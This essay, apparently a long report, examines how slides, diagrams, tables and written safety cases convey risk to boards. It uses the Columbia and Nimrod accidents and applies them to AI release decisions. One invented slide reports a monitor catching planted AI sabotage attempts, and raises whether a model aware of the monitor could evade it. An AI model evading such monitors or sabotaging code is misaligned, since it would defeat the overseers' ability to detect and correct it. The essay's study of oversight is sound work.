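The comparison may have been unfair to the bullet slides. They had about twice as many words on average as the assertion-evidence slides, and only 64% of them had a relevant graphic, compared with all of the assertion-evidence slides. On most of the assertion-evidence slides, parts of the graphic also appeared just as the narrator mentioned them, which never happened on the bullet slides. Alley also wrote a book recommending the assertion-evidence design.

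The researchers modelled the bullet slides on common engineering practice, so it's fair to conclude that a carefully designed deck beats a typical one. But they changed too many things at once to show how much the sentence headings contributed. Wolfe, Alley and Garner (2012), in *High-quality Visual Evidence on Presentation Slides May Offset the Negative Effects*, had already suggested that good graphics might make up for phrase headings and repeated text. Farkas leaves open whether sentence headings improve presentations at all.

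### What happens to a spoken caveat

*Assertion-Evidence Slides Appear to Lead to Better Comprehension and Recall* (Garner, Alley and colleagues, 2011) reports an earlier experiment with less favorable results for the assertion-evidence design. In it, 55 students watched a six-minute talk on MRI with bullet slides, and 56 watched it with assertion-evidence slides. The second group did somewhat better on complex ideas, but only some of the differences were statistically significant. One significant result was a combined score on three questions asked a week later. The researchers had left two other questions out of that score, and the groups did about equally well on those.

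The narrator read several cancer statistics aloud to both groups. Some were on both sets of slides, and both groups recalled 87% of them straight afterwards. Others were only on the bullet slides, and the bullet group recalled 69% of these, compared with 39% for the students who had only heard them. In the bullet group, 60% recalled the number of breast cancer cases diagnosed in a year, compared with 17% in the other group.

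These were students remembering statistics, and a director about to make a decision may listen more closely. I still expect directors to forget many spoken caveats. If a presenter puts Claude Mythos Preview's 3-in-10 result on a slide and mentions the lack of defenders only aloud, some directors will remember only the score.

Slides may even draw attention away from the speaker. *PowerPoint Presentation Flaws and Failures* (Kosslyn, Kievit and colleagues, 2012) cites an experiment in which students recalled more of what a lecturer said in a traditional lecture than in one with PowerPoint. Other studies found no such harm, and Kosslyn and colleagues think the mixed results may be partly due to differences in the quality of the slides.

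To study common flaws in slide presentations, they drew up eight principles from research on perception, memory and comprehension. For example, people's attention goes to whatever looks most different from its surroundings, and they can hold only about four groups of items in mind at once. The Boeing slide, with eleven sentences at six levels, fits that four-group limit badly.

Their first study found that presenters often broke these principles, and that business slideshows were generally no better or worse than academic ones. In the second, people reported noticing such problems in presentations and finding them annoying. But in the third, observers weren't very accurate at recognising when a slide broke a particular rule, and often couldn't explain the problem even when they were right. A presenter would therefore do better to ask a colleague what a slide means and what its limits are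 than to rely on the colleague glancing through the deck.

### Rewriting an AI evaluation slide

Here is an invented example. A developer wants to let a new model work on the company's code for up to a day at a time, while a second AI system monitors it for sabotage. Testers planted 200 sabotage attempts to see how many the monitor would catch. In the usual style, the slide might look like this:

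> Monitoring evaluation: results
>
> - Strong performance across test suite (94% detection)
> - Significant improvement on previous monitor
> - Test conditions
>   - Attempts generated with earlier model
>   - Task length ≤1 hour

A full-sentence version would look quite different:

> The monitor caught 188 of 200 sabotage attempts, but all of them came from a weaker model than the one we want to release. It caught 119 of 120 attempts on tasks under ten minutes and 69 of 80 on tasks of about an hour. We have not tested it on attempts by the new model or on tasks longer than an hour, though tasks will last up to a day in use.

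A director who remembers only the second slide's heading will remember the result and its main limit. The breakdown also shows a difference that the 94% figure did not show. The monitor missed fewer than 1% of attempts in short tasks but about 14% in hour-long ones, and the model's real tasks will be much longer. On a projected slide, two bars would show this difference faster than the two lines of text.

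I left out the improvement on the previous monitor because the board has to decide whether this one is good enough. The new slide makes a weaker case for release, as the evidence warrants. But an author who wants the heading to fit on one line will probably cut everything after the comma, leaving a true and reassuring statement that is nearly as misleading as the original.

Even the better slide leaves out how the testers designed their attempts, how often the monitor raised false alarms, and whether a model that knew about the monitor could evade it. A board should have those details in writing.

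### When the deck travels without the speaker

Farkas defends slides partly because a speaker is there to explain them. The text shows the structure of an argument and the speaker supplies the detail, so he thinks Tufte is wrong to judge slides as though they had to contain everything. That is a good defence of a live presentation, but it fails for a deck sent by email. Although NASA's engineers presented the Columbia slides in person, the slides also circulated as email attachments, and anyone who saw only the attachment had to work out what "it" referred to without a speaker's help.

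A deck that works well in a live talk may work badly as a document. The MRI experiments support using few words and good pictures when presenting live. But if Garner and colleagues had emailed their assertion-evidence slides without the recording, the recipients would not have learned how many cases of breast cancer doctors diagnosed that year, a figure the wordier bullet slides included.

The experiments offer little guidance on decks that people read alone. Moulton and colleagues excluded printed slides and files from their comparison. Alley and colleagues tested students who could keep the slides and study from them, which is closer to how a board uses a circulated deck, but those students could also attend the lectures.

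Slides also sometimes become the minutes of a meeting, so that nobody can later establish who said what, Paul Byron Pattak, a consultant to several US government commissions, wrote on Tufte's site. He added that some presenters hadn't submitted the text that went with their slides because they didn't think the commission would be interested. After an AI release, a regulator could have the 94% figure but no way to find out whether anyone told the board about the weaker model.

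Farkas and Tufte disagree about most other things, but both think a deck shouldn't replace a report, and the Board objected to the same habit at NASA. I think they are right, though no trial with AI decision-makers supports them. Directors should get a written paper before the meeting and a short deck for the discussion. Any limit that could change the decision should be on the slide next to the result. If the deck has to circulate alone, its author can at least put the missing explanation on PowerPoint's notes pages, as Farkas suggests.

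## Is a safety argument clearer as a diagram, a table or prose?

A paper sent to directors before they meet can set out the safety argument as a diagram, a table or prose. Engineers in aerospace, railways and defence often use diagrams, and several researchers want AI developers to do the same. Other engineers use tables or prose. In the most direct comparisons so far, people found facts about security risks more reliably in tables than in diagrams. But the diagrams showed attacks on computer systems, not safety arguments, and nobody had to judge whether an argument was good.

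### How the diagrams work

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the 1990s. By 2005 a growing number of European companies had adopted it for safety-critical work, according to *Combining software evidence* (2005). It has six main elements:

- A goal is a claim, such as "the control system is acceptably safe".
- A strategy explains how the author splits a goal into smaller goals, for example by taking each known hazard in turn.
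- A solution is the evidence for a goal, such as a calculation of how likely a failure is.
- Context is information the reader needs to interpret another element, such as a definition of "acceptably safe".
- An assumption is a statement the author takes as true without arguing for it.
- A justification explains why a piece of evidence is enough.

Most elements have their own shape, but assumptions and justifications are both ovals, marked with an A or J beside them. The main goal goes at the top, and the reader follows the lines down through smaller goals to the evidence. Another symbol marks goals that the author has not yet developed, so readers can see which parts of the argument are unfinished.

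Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has fewer elements. An argument box between a claim and its support describes the step from one to the other. The author can split a claim into parts (decomposition), replace it with a similar claim that is easier to assess (substitution), or support it directly with evidence (evidence incorporation). Each step can also have a side-claim explaining why the support is sufficient. Some authors add three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

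Both notations have rules about which boxes can connect, but a diagram can follow them all and still contain a bad argument. The text inside the boxes is ordinary language, so Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* classes both notations as informal, along with prose and tables.

### Five ways to write the argument down

In *Safety Case Notations*, a 2008 NASA working paper, Holloway admits that he finds GSN difficult. He sets out one small argument in five kinds of text. The argument is that a control system is acceptably safe because its makers have dealt with three hazards and developed its software rigorously enough.

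Ordinary prose is the simplest format. Structured prose keeps the sentences but labels each claim, strategy and piece of evidence. The outline puts each element on its own numbered and indented line. The proof has two columns, as in school geometry, with statements on the left and reasons on the right. The last version imitates the programming language LISP, with nested brackets and short names such as "H1Elim", so a board is unlikely to read it.

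These versions don't all contain the same information. In the outline, Holloway claims that engineers developed one protection system to "IL 4", a grade of rigour, and gives the evidence. The outline leaves out the claim that the hazards require grade 4, so the reader has to trust that grade 4 is high enough. In the proof, that requirement has its own numbered line. Text can therefore also expose a missing step, if the format has a place for that step.

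One sentence in the prose version gives the goal as showing that all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", where the second "identified" should be "eliminated". As written, the claim is true of any list of hazards, but the sentence reads so smoothly that the mistake is easy to miss.

Engineers have not settled on text with diagrams in a supporting role, although Holloway expected them to because lawyers and philosophers argue almost entirely in prose. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) now officially defines the diagram notation GSN and includes a procedure for reviewing arguments.

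Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, proposed two text formats, one laid out like a short paper and the other as a table. They observe that someone new to a diagram has to learn what every symbol means, and where to start, before following the argument. They recommend the short paper for readers who don't know the system well. It gives the conclusion, lists the supporting claims, and then argues for each one, starting from the evidence. They also advise stating each assumption only once, because repetition may make readers more confident in the system than they should be. They based the design on research into learning, but didn't test it on people who assess safety.

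### One AI argument in three formats

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example for comparing formats. It expands a published template for arguing that an AI system is not capable enough to add to the danger of cyberattacks. The template's top-level claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

One branch of the argument, whose details are all hypothetical, is about new types of attack. Nobody can test a system for these beforehand, because nobody knows what they would look like. The argument is therefore that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within 7 days, and that no new type of attack in the past caused more than $1 billion in losses in the 7 days after its detection.

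The 7-day claim has three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within a day, the developer revises the safety case, and an emergency protocol takes the system offline. The versions below paraphrase this part of the case and leave out some of the support for the first two sub-claims.

As a diagram, the argument is a small tree. The 7-day claim is in a box at the top, with an argument box marked "decomposition" under it. Lines run from the argument box to the three sub-claims, which are side by side. The argument box also has a side-claim next to it that the three activities happen in sequence, with no delay between them. A successful test of the emergency protocol is below the third sub-claim as evidence, with a side-claim that the test was representative of real conditions. A defeater points at that side-claim because there is evidence that staff won't follow the protocol under pressure.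 Another defeater points at the first sub-claim because monitoring may be too slow.

The same content fits in a table:

| Claim | Support | What else must be true | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer detects a new type of attack and takes the system offline within 7 days | The three claims below | The three activities follow one another without delay | There may be delays between them |
| 1. Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day | Evidence about monitoring | | Monitoring may be too slow |
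| 2. The developer revises the safety case | Evidence about revision | | |
| 3. The emergency protocol takes the system offline | A successful test of the protocol | The test was representative of real conditions | Staff may not follow the protocol under pressure |

In prose, it might read like this:

> If someone uses the system for a new type of attack, we expect to take it offline within seven days. Our monitoring should detect the attack within one day, though it may be slower. We would then revise the safety case and use our emergency protocol to take the system offline. Seven days is enough only if there is no delay between these steps. The protocol worked in a test, but we have evidence that staff would not follow it under pressure.

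The diagram is best for showing how far a doubt spreads. If staff won't follow the protocol, the third sub-claim loses its support, and a reader can trace the lines up from it to the 7-day claim and then to the top-level claim. In Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues use, if reviewers uphold a doubt about a claim, that claim and every claim above it count as unsupported.

But the seven days have to cover all three steps in turn, and placing the boxes side by side makes the steps look simultaneous. The lines also don't show whether the 7-day claim needs every sub-claim or just one. A newcomer has to get both points from the wording of the side-claim.

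A director can read down the table's last column and see every doubt in a few seconds. Empty cells are also easy to spot. Someone would probably ask what else must be true for the first two sub-claims, which is a good question, although those cells are empty here only to keep the example short. However, the table doesn't show that a doubt in the bottom row threatens the claim in the top one.

Prose is best at conveying order and emphasis. Words such as "then", "only if" and "so" show how the steps depend on each other without symbols. But if the author deleted the sentence about delays, the paragraph would read just as well and few directors would notice the omission, whereas the table would have an empty cell.

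None of the three formats reveals that the seven days are counted from different starting points. Barrett and colleagues word the claim as the maximum time to detect an attack and take the system offline, which includes the time before detection. Elsewhere they describe it as taking the system offline within seven days of detection. The historical claim about losses also counts from detection, so it doesn't cover any damage done before anyone notices the attack. In their checklist for authors, Barrett and colleagues warn against terms that change meaning between levels of an argument. The prose version above is also unclear, because it doesn't specify when the seven days begin.

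### Tables against diagrams

The best experiments on tables and diagrams come from computer security. In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues gave people the results of a risk assessment either as a table or as a diagram in a notation called CORAS. The diagram used lines to connect icons for attackers, weaknesses, incidents and the things at risk. The table followed a template from NIST, the US standards agency, with a row for each attack.

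The first study involved 69 students in Italy and Brazil, who each saw one format. The second involved 83 master's students and graduates on a professional course in Italy, who used both formats on different cases. They had a short introduction to the notations and 40 minutes to answer twelve questions, and could look at the material throughout.

The researchers scored the answers on precision, the share of a person's answers that were right, and recall, the share of the right answers that the person found. A simple question involved one piece of information and one relationship, such as which harms could affect a particular asset. A complex question involved more of these, or a judgement such as which harm was worst.

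*Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* (Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, 2017) reports a similar, later experiment, run online with 61 professionals, who averaged more than nine years of work experience. It added a third format, a diagram with the same layout as CORAS but with written labels such as "Threat" and "Vulnerability" instead of icons. The table below gives average scores from all three studies. The last two columns combine precision and recall.

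| Participants | Format | Precision | Recall | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 students | Table | 86% | 89% | 94% | 82% |
| 69 students | Diagram with icons | 80% | 73% | 80% | 73% |
| 83 students and graduates | Table | 92% | 88% | 93% | 89% |
| 83 students and graduates | Diagram with icons | 82% | 68% | 76% | 73% |
| 61 professionals | Table | 92% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
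| 61 professionals | Diagram with labels | 83% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| 61 professionals | Diagram with icons | 68% | 62% | 66% | 63% |

People did better with tables in every comparison, and the gap was larger for recall than for precision. So people with diagrams mostly went wrong by leaving things out. That is worrying for safety decisions, because a director who has missed one of three serious risks has no reason to go back and look for it.

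People with tables did somewhat worse on complex questions than on simple ones, although among the professionals the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Even so, in all three studies people scored higher on complex questions with a table than on simple questions with a diagram.

This result is not what cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, would predict. According to the theory, people solve problems best when the format matches the task, so tables should suit looking up single facts and diagrams should suit questions about how things are connected. Most of the questions were about connections, so the diagrams should have done well. The researchers who ran the student studies, some of whom had invented a well-known graphical method, were surprised.

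Labunets and colleagues explain the result by noting that a table row connects items, just as a line in a diagram does. A reader who finds "cyber criminal" in one column can read across the row to the weakness, the harm and the remedy. In a diagram, the first harm is just as easy to find, but finding the second means going back to a fork and following another branch, and people often stop too early. The researchers expect diagrams to work as well as tables when questions become too complex to answer row by row. This prediction is plausible, but they made it after seeing the results and haven't tested it.

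### How much of this applies to safety arguments?

The experiment with professionals had a serious fault. In five of the twelve questions, people with diagrams saw terms from the table instead of terms from their diagrams. Labunets and colleagues discarded those questions for everyone, but the confusion may have slowed people with diagrams and made them less confident on the others. The true advantage of tables could well be smaller than the difference in scores. The student studies found the same pattern, though, so the fault probably doesn't fully explain the result.

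A bigger limitation is that the participants were looking things up, whereas a director also has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. None of these studies tested that. Another limitation is that CORAS diagrams show how an attack might unfold, while GSN and CAE diagrams show reasons for believing a claim. A diagram could be worse for finding facts and better for criticising an argument.

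The results for labels probably do carry over to GSN. Replacing icons with words raised average precision among the professionals from 68% to 83%, and recall from 62% to 77%, although the gain in recall was less certain statistically. GSN boxes contain full sentences, so they are easier to read than CORAS icons, but GSN still relies on a shape and a single letter to distinguish an assumption from a claim. A director who doesn't know the symbols could mistake an assumption for something the developer has established. Writing "Assumption" in the box would prevent that with almost no effort.

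Prior knowledge also affects how well people understand diagrams. In an experiment by Ottensooser and colleagues, which Labunets and colleagues describe, everyone understood written descriptions of business processes well, but only students who already knew the notation understood the diagrams well. Most of the security professionals rated themselves competent or better with diagrams, and all of them could watch a video tutorial beforehand. A board member who isn't competent with diagrams and hasn't seen a tutorial would probably do worse.

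Asking directors which format they prefer won't show which is clearest. In earlier studies by members of the same team, people who carried out a risk assessment themselves usually thought the graphical method was easier and more effective, but they often got no better results with it.

Two smaller experiments had results more favourable to diagrams. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models*, de la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2017) tested 16 undergraduates in Madrid on the requirements in aviation and railway safety standards. Each student worked from two pages of one standard and from diagrams of part of the other. Average scores were 17% higher with the diagrams, but with so few students the difference could easily be due to chance. None disagreed that the diagrams helped them understand how concepts were related, though seven disagreed that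 they were easy to understand.

Safety standards are notoriously hard to read, so this was a comparison with difficult prose. A diagram might help someone reading a 186-page risk report for the same reason, but it would have less of an advantage over a clear two-page summary.

*An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) compared text with graphics as ways of adding risk information to a diagram of how a system's parts interact. The group given text and the group given graphics understood the information equally well, but the graphics group took 23% less time per task on average. Both groups were reading a diagram, so the experiment doesn't show that a diagram is faster to read than prose.

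### Does the notation change what people write?

The format may affect which argument the author makes, as well as what readers understand. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of a safety argument. A later paper, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), cites the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes.

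His explanation is that an engineer using GSN starts with the claim that the system is safe and then looks for ways to support it. Prose that starts from the same claim would have this problem too, so GSN may not be the only cause. The notation also has few ways to express doubt. An author can colour a claim yellow to indicate evidence against it, but GSN has no way to work out what follows from that. The author also can't show that one piece of evidence matters much more than the two beside it.

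The experience of Hobbs's employer, BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, is more informative. Between 2010 and 2016 the company prepared six safety cases for the same product, each in two versions, one in GSN and one as a network of probabilities. All six satisfied the auditors. For its 2018 certification, the company kept GSN but told its engineers to record every reason they could think of to doubt that the product was safe, and then try to eliminate each one. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed.

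One of these concerned automatic checks on new code. In earlier years, when asked whether they published the results of these checks with each change, the programmers said they did. In 2018 they were asked instead whether they could think of any time this hadn't happened. Some of them then admitted to a long-standing worry that people didn't always publish new results after revising a change. They had never thought it serious enough to report.

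This is one company's account of its own success, and a seventh look at any product might turn up something new. But the company kept its diagrams when it changed the question, so the improvement can't have come from abandoning them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) similarly argues that engineers can make safety cases substantially better without new notations or tools. It warns that people who treat the case as paperwork tend to write it after the fact, when confirmation bias is hardest to avoid.

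For AI, a "doubts" column in the table or a set of defeaters in the diagram would give authors a reason to ask staff awkward questions about their doubts. A developer's staff may well have worries like those of the QNX programmers that nobody has asked about directly, such as the monitoring team being thinly staffed at weekends.

### Who should get the diagram?

Diagrams are most useful to people who know how to read them. Barrett and colleagues argue that writing out a side-claim alerts developers and reviewers to a place where the argument could fail. In the 7-day example, a reviewer who sees "no delay between them" in its own box will naturally ask who has the authority to shut the system down on a Sunday night. A trained reviewer can also check every box for missing support, which is tedious to do in a long report. None of this comes from a trial with reviewers, but the reasoning is sound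 and the 7-day example supports it.

A diagram also makes a safety case easier to update. When a test result changes, an engineer can follow the lines up to the claims that depend on it, whereas with prose someone has to reread the whole document to find them.

Directors mostly do a different job. They see a safety case a few times a year, have perhaps an hour for it, and need to know what the conclusion depends on and what could make it wrong. The evidence favours giving them a table of the main claims, with the support, conditions and doubts beside each one, and a few paragraphs explaining how the claims fit together. The eight numbered claims in Anthropic's August risk report are already close to Holloway's outline and would be easy to put in such a table. A director who wants the diagram should still be able to get it, ideally with someone on hand to explain the symbols.

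The developer then has two versions of one argument, and they can become inconsistent. Someone who didn't write the table should check it against the diagram, looking especially for side-claims missing from the table. These are often only a few words long. For example, Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it reported its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

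## Do long written safety cases help readers judge, or only reassure them?

A director's table of claims usually summarises a much longer document. Anyone could check the argument there, but people may approve the document just because it exists. In the best-documented example, an independent adviser signed off the safety case for the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, without reading the supporting reports.

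### The Nimrod handover

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot-air duct low in the fuselage, where the crew couldn't reach the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for two years, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

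The danger dated from about 1969, when the manufacturer first fitted the duct. In September 2002, new regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft, so that engineers would find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before an accident. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. They finished in 2005, the year before the fire.

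BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open", or unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, a catastrophic fire caused by the duct, so the figures can't be added together. According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. It deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained, many of them with only a vague recommendation of further work.

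The ministry's team hadn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports. The ministry's team later rated H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

Slides may have played a part. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, recalled that the handover and sign-off took place in a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon", though the Review's executive summary doesn't mention slides. But either a slide or a memo would have had room for the two percentages the customer most needed to know.

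### Errors that reading would not reveal

A careful reader of BAE's reports would have noticed the open hazards, but not everything else that was wrong. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from Britain's military air regulator, lists several statements in the case that were false or far too optimistic:

| Statement in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
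|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system reduced the danger in the area around the duct | The area had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

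Nobody could have found these errors by studying the text, however clearly BAE had written it. A mechanic would probably have spotted the last one quickly. But very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew that the safety case existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site in Chadderton. The regulator adds that believing in the nonexistent fire suppression system could have discouraged people from thinking harder about the fire hazard.

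This can happen with much simpler systems than aircraft. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* describes a butcher whose food-safety plan included a false claim about quality awards and physically impossible cooling rates for meat. Inspectors missed these problems. The plan also didn't cover bought-in products, and mistakes with those products caused a disease outbreak. An AI developer might similarly write that its staff investigate every monitoring alarm within an hour. A director can't check that by reading the safety case, but could ask someone who works the night shift.

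### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave called the wider problem "paper safety", meaning a culture of producing safety documents at the expense of real safety. He found that military safety cases were too long, obscure and repetitive, and that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Ministry teams routinely paid consultants to write them, some of whom may never have seen the type of aircraft. The length often helped justify an invoice or gave the report a "thud factor". *Safety Case Development* warns that the volume of detailed analysis can obscure a safety case's main argument.

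The complaint also covers diagrams and slides. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) described safety as increasingly "a paper, coloured diagram and PowerPoints exercise" and listed "PowerPoint engineering" among twelve parallels with the loss of Columbia. He has also seen GSN diagrams that were yards long. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a former regulator's account, quotes his conclusion that there was "a yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety".

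He proposed that safety cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite, which he abbreviated as SHAPED. He wanted one case for each type of aircraft, backed by a single risk register, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk and that nobody should assume safety.

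Most of this would suit AI. Anthropic's August report, for example, is not succinct at 186 pages. "Home-grown" is harder to apply. For the Nimrod, it meant moving the work from the manufacturer to the armed forces and their regulator. An AI developer is often both manufacturer and operator, so a home-grown case would draw on the staff who know the system best, but a company that wants to sell the system would still be writing it.

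The SHAPED principles come from an accident inquiry, and nobody has shown that following them leads to better decisions. A shorter Nimrod case might simply have omitted more hazards. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash was more careful about length. It concluded that a safety case can leave out the detailed assessment of each risk if it states the methods used and where to find the details.

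Better writing also wouldn't have given the ministry's team more time. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% while Nimrod crews flew more missions over Iraq and Afghanistan. The team's leader said he had felt "abandoned" by his superiors.

The same chapter describes an accurate warning that officials dismissed. In 1998, a review team reported that understaffing and a loss of experience in the Nimrod force threatened safety. Officials called its concerns "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". They judged the warning partly by how it sounded. Six years later, their successors accepted a bad safety case that looked complete.

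### Does arguing for safety make people overconfident?

Nancy Leveson, a professor of engineering at MIT, thinks the basic idea of a safety case is flawed. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she objects that one can always make such an argument, and that people who have to prove a system is safe will favour evidence that it is. This confirmation bias may also affect readers, because a regulator who follows the developer's argument step by step can end up sharing the developer's outlook instead of challenging it.

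Her alternative is for regulators to require specific steps. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that following a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because the developer doesn't choose what to show the regulator. This is a good point about selection, but engineers still have to interpret what they find at each step, and can do so generously. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, the reviewers of civil aircraft didn't suffer badly from it.

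*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a message on the same list, disputes this name for the problem. It also points out that some systems are safe even though the argument for their safety has many gaps. METR took this view of Anthropic's February report, but it also had its own tests and months of public use to rely on. A board deciding before a release may have little evidence besides the argument.

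Defenders of safety cases blame the way people write and review them. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some of the criticisms rest on false premises, though they consider confirmation bias a credible worry. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* says a good safety case also examines why the system may be unsafe. Hobbs is more pessimistic and writes that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

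Supporters and critics of safety cases both cite the Nimrod accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* contains the claim that the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. That overstates the view of Haddon-Cave, who wrote the report. He blamed the Nimrod's safety case and the way the ministry ran the safety case system, but called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them.

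The accident is weak evidence that a safety case biases its readers, because the most important readers hardly read it. It shows more about the people who wrote the safety case, who assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. Engineers working through a mandatory checklist could have made the same assumption. Leveson is probably right that asking people to prove safety gives them a bad incentive. That is a reason to also ask them for evidence that the system is unsafe, which can be done without abolishing the safety case.

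Her alternative would also be hard to adopt for AI, which doesn't have settled standards yet. A regulator could still borrow its best feature by naming certain tests in advance and requiring developers to report the results, whatever they are.

### Are AI safety cases repeating the mistake?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases could become paper safety too. Their main complaint is that most published proposals treat the case as a justification for release, written after the model exists. In aerospace, they argue, a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the argument. They want AI developers to start the case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. It would then cover earlier choices, such as changing the training to limit what a model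 can do with dangerous biology.

If directors first see a safety case a week before release, they can delay or restrict the model, but changing its training would be very expensive. Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, coined the term "apologetic safety case" for one whose authors start after the design is final and explain away whatever they find. Directors could ask the authors what they changed as a result of writing the case. If nothing changed, the case may well have been a paperwork exercise.

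Two criticisms from AI researchers are more fundamental. Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Bowen and colleagues read a 1997 British defence standard as allowing testing to stop once evaluators have confirmed a single compelling case. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks, and that work on it continues as long as the system is in use. That is a fair description of what safety cases are for, but the Nimrod's safety case was supposed to work that way too, so the critics' worry about practice remains.

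Feakins and colleagues also question why AI developers should use safety cases if they don't adopt the methods behind them. The usual justification is that safety cases have worked in other industries, but that doesn't support the AI version if it has little in common with the original. This reasoning is sound, but the premise that safety cases have worked elsewhere is shaky. Habli, who co-wrote the paper, has acknowledged with Alexander and Hawkins that the effectiveness of safety cases is largely untested.

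Their example is a GSN diagram whose top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Leveson would presumably object to starting from that goal. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled", because no system is absolutely safe. The lower levels of the diagram argue this by setting out controls on two hazards during development, at deployment and afterwards.

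### What a busy reader can ask for

The simplest request is a one-page summary, but it has to include the weak parts of the argument. UK government guidance on defence safety cases asks authors to state their assumptions, for example about staff numbers, training and the operating environment. Kelly warns against tidy approximations such as "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", followed by a reference to a log in which the situation is much messier. An honest summary for the 2004 handover might have read like this invented one:

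> The Nimrod safety case is unfinished. We have left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. These hazards include H73, a possible catastrophic fire if fuel reaches a hot-air duct. We have assumed that this area has automatic fire suppression and that the duct is used only while the engines start. Nobody who flies or maintains the aircraft has checked these assumptions. We do not recommend signing off the case.

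Anyone who read that page would have found it hard to sign anything. The page would also have been easy to send to Kinloss, where someone could have corrected both assumptions. But a page like this works only if its author is honest, so someone else should check it against the full case, as with a table of claims. Such a check might have caught the "0 of 16" in Anthropic's summary of its staff survey.

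Directors can also ask for defeaters to be listed beside the claims they threaten, for example in a "doubts" column of a table. The right-hand column of the Nimrod table above is roughly what mechanics and aircrew could have contributed. BAE's list of open hazards already recorded doubts, but a long list that gives a fatal fire the same space as a trivial fault doesn't help anyone decide. A safety case should put the doubts that could reverse the decision first and name who is dealing with each one.

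A more demanding option is for an independent reviewer to write the opposing case. Matthew Squair, an engineer in the same 2014 discussion as Leveson, would trust a safety case more if it argued why the system was unsafe. He wanted people to challenge the case with independent methods and evidence, as they would a scientific hypothesis. The Military Aviation Authority warns that safety cases can't work without people who have the skills to criticise them, and that organisations often overlook those skills.

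Clymer and colleagues have proposed something similar for AI, with reviewers assessing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected them. That history provides little evidence about whether a board would benefit from reading both cases.

QinetiQ was independent too, but it could sign a form without opening the reports. Writing a specific argument against a safety case without reading it is much harder. The reviewer would need time and access to the system, and would be biased towards finding danger. Directors might also settle halfway between a strong case and a weak one. No trial has tested this with a board.

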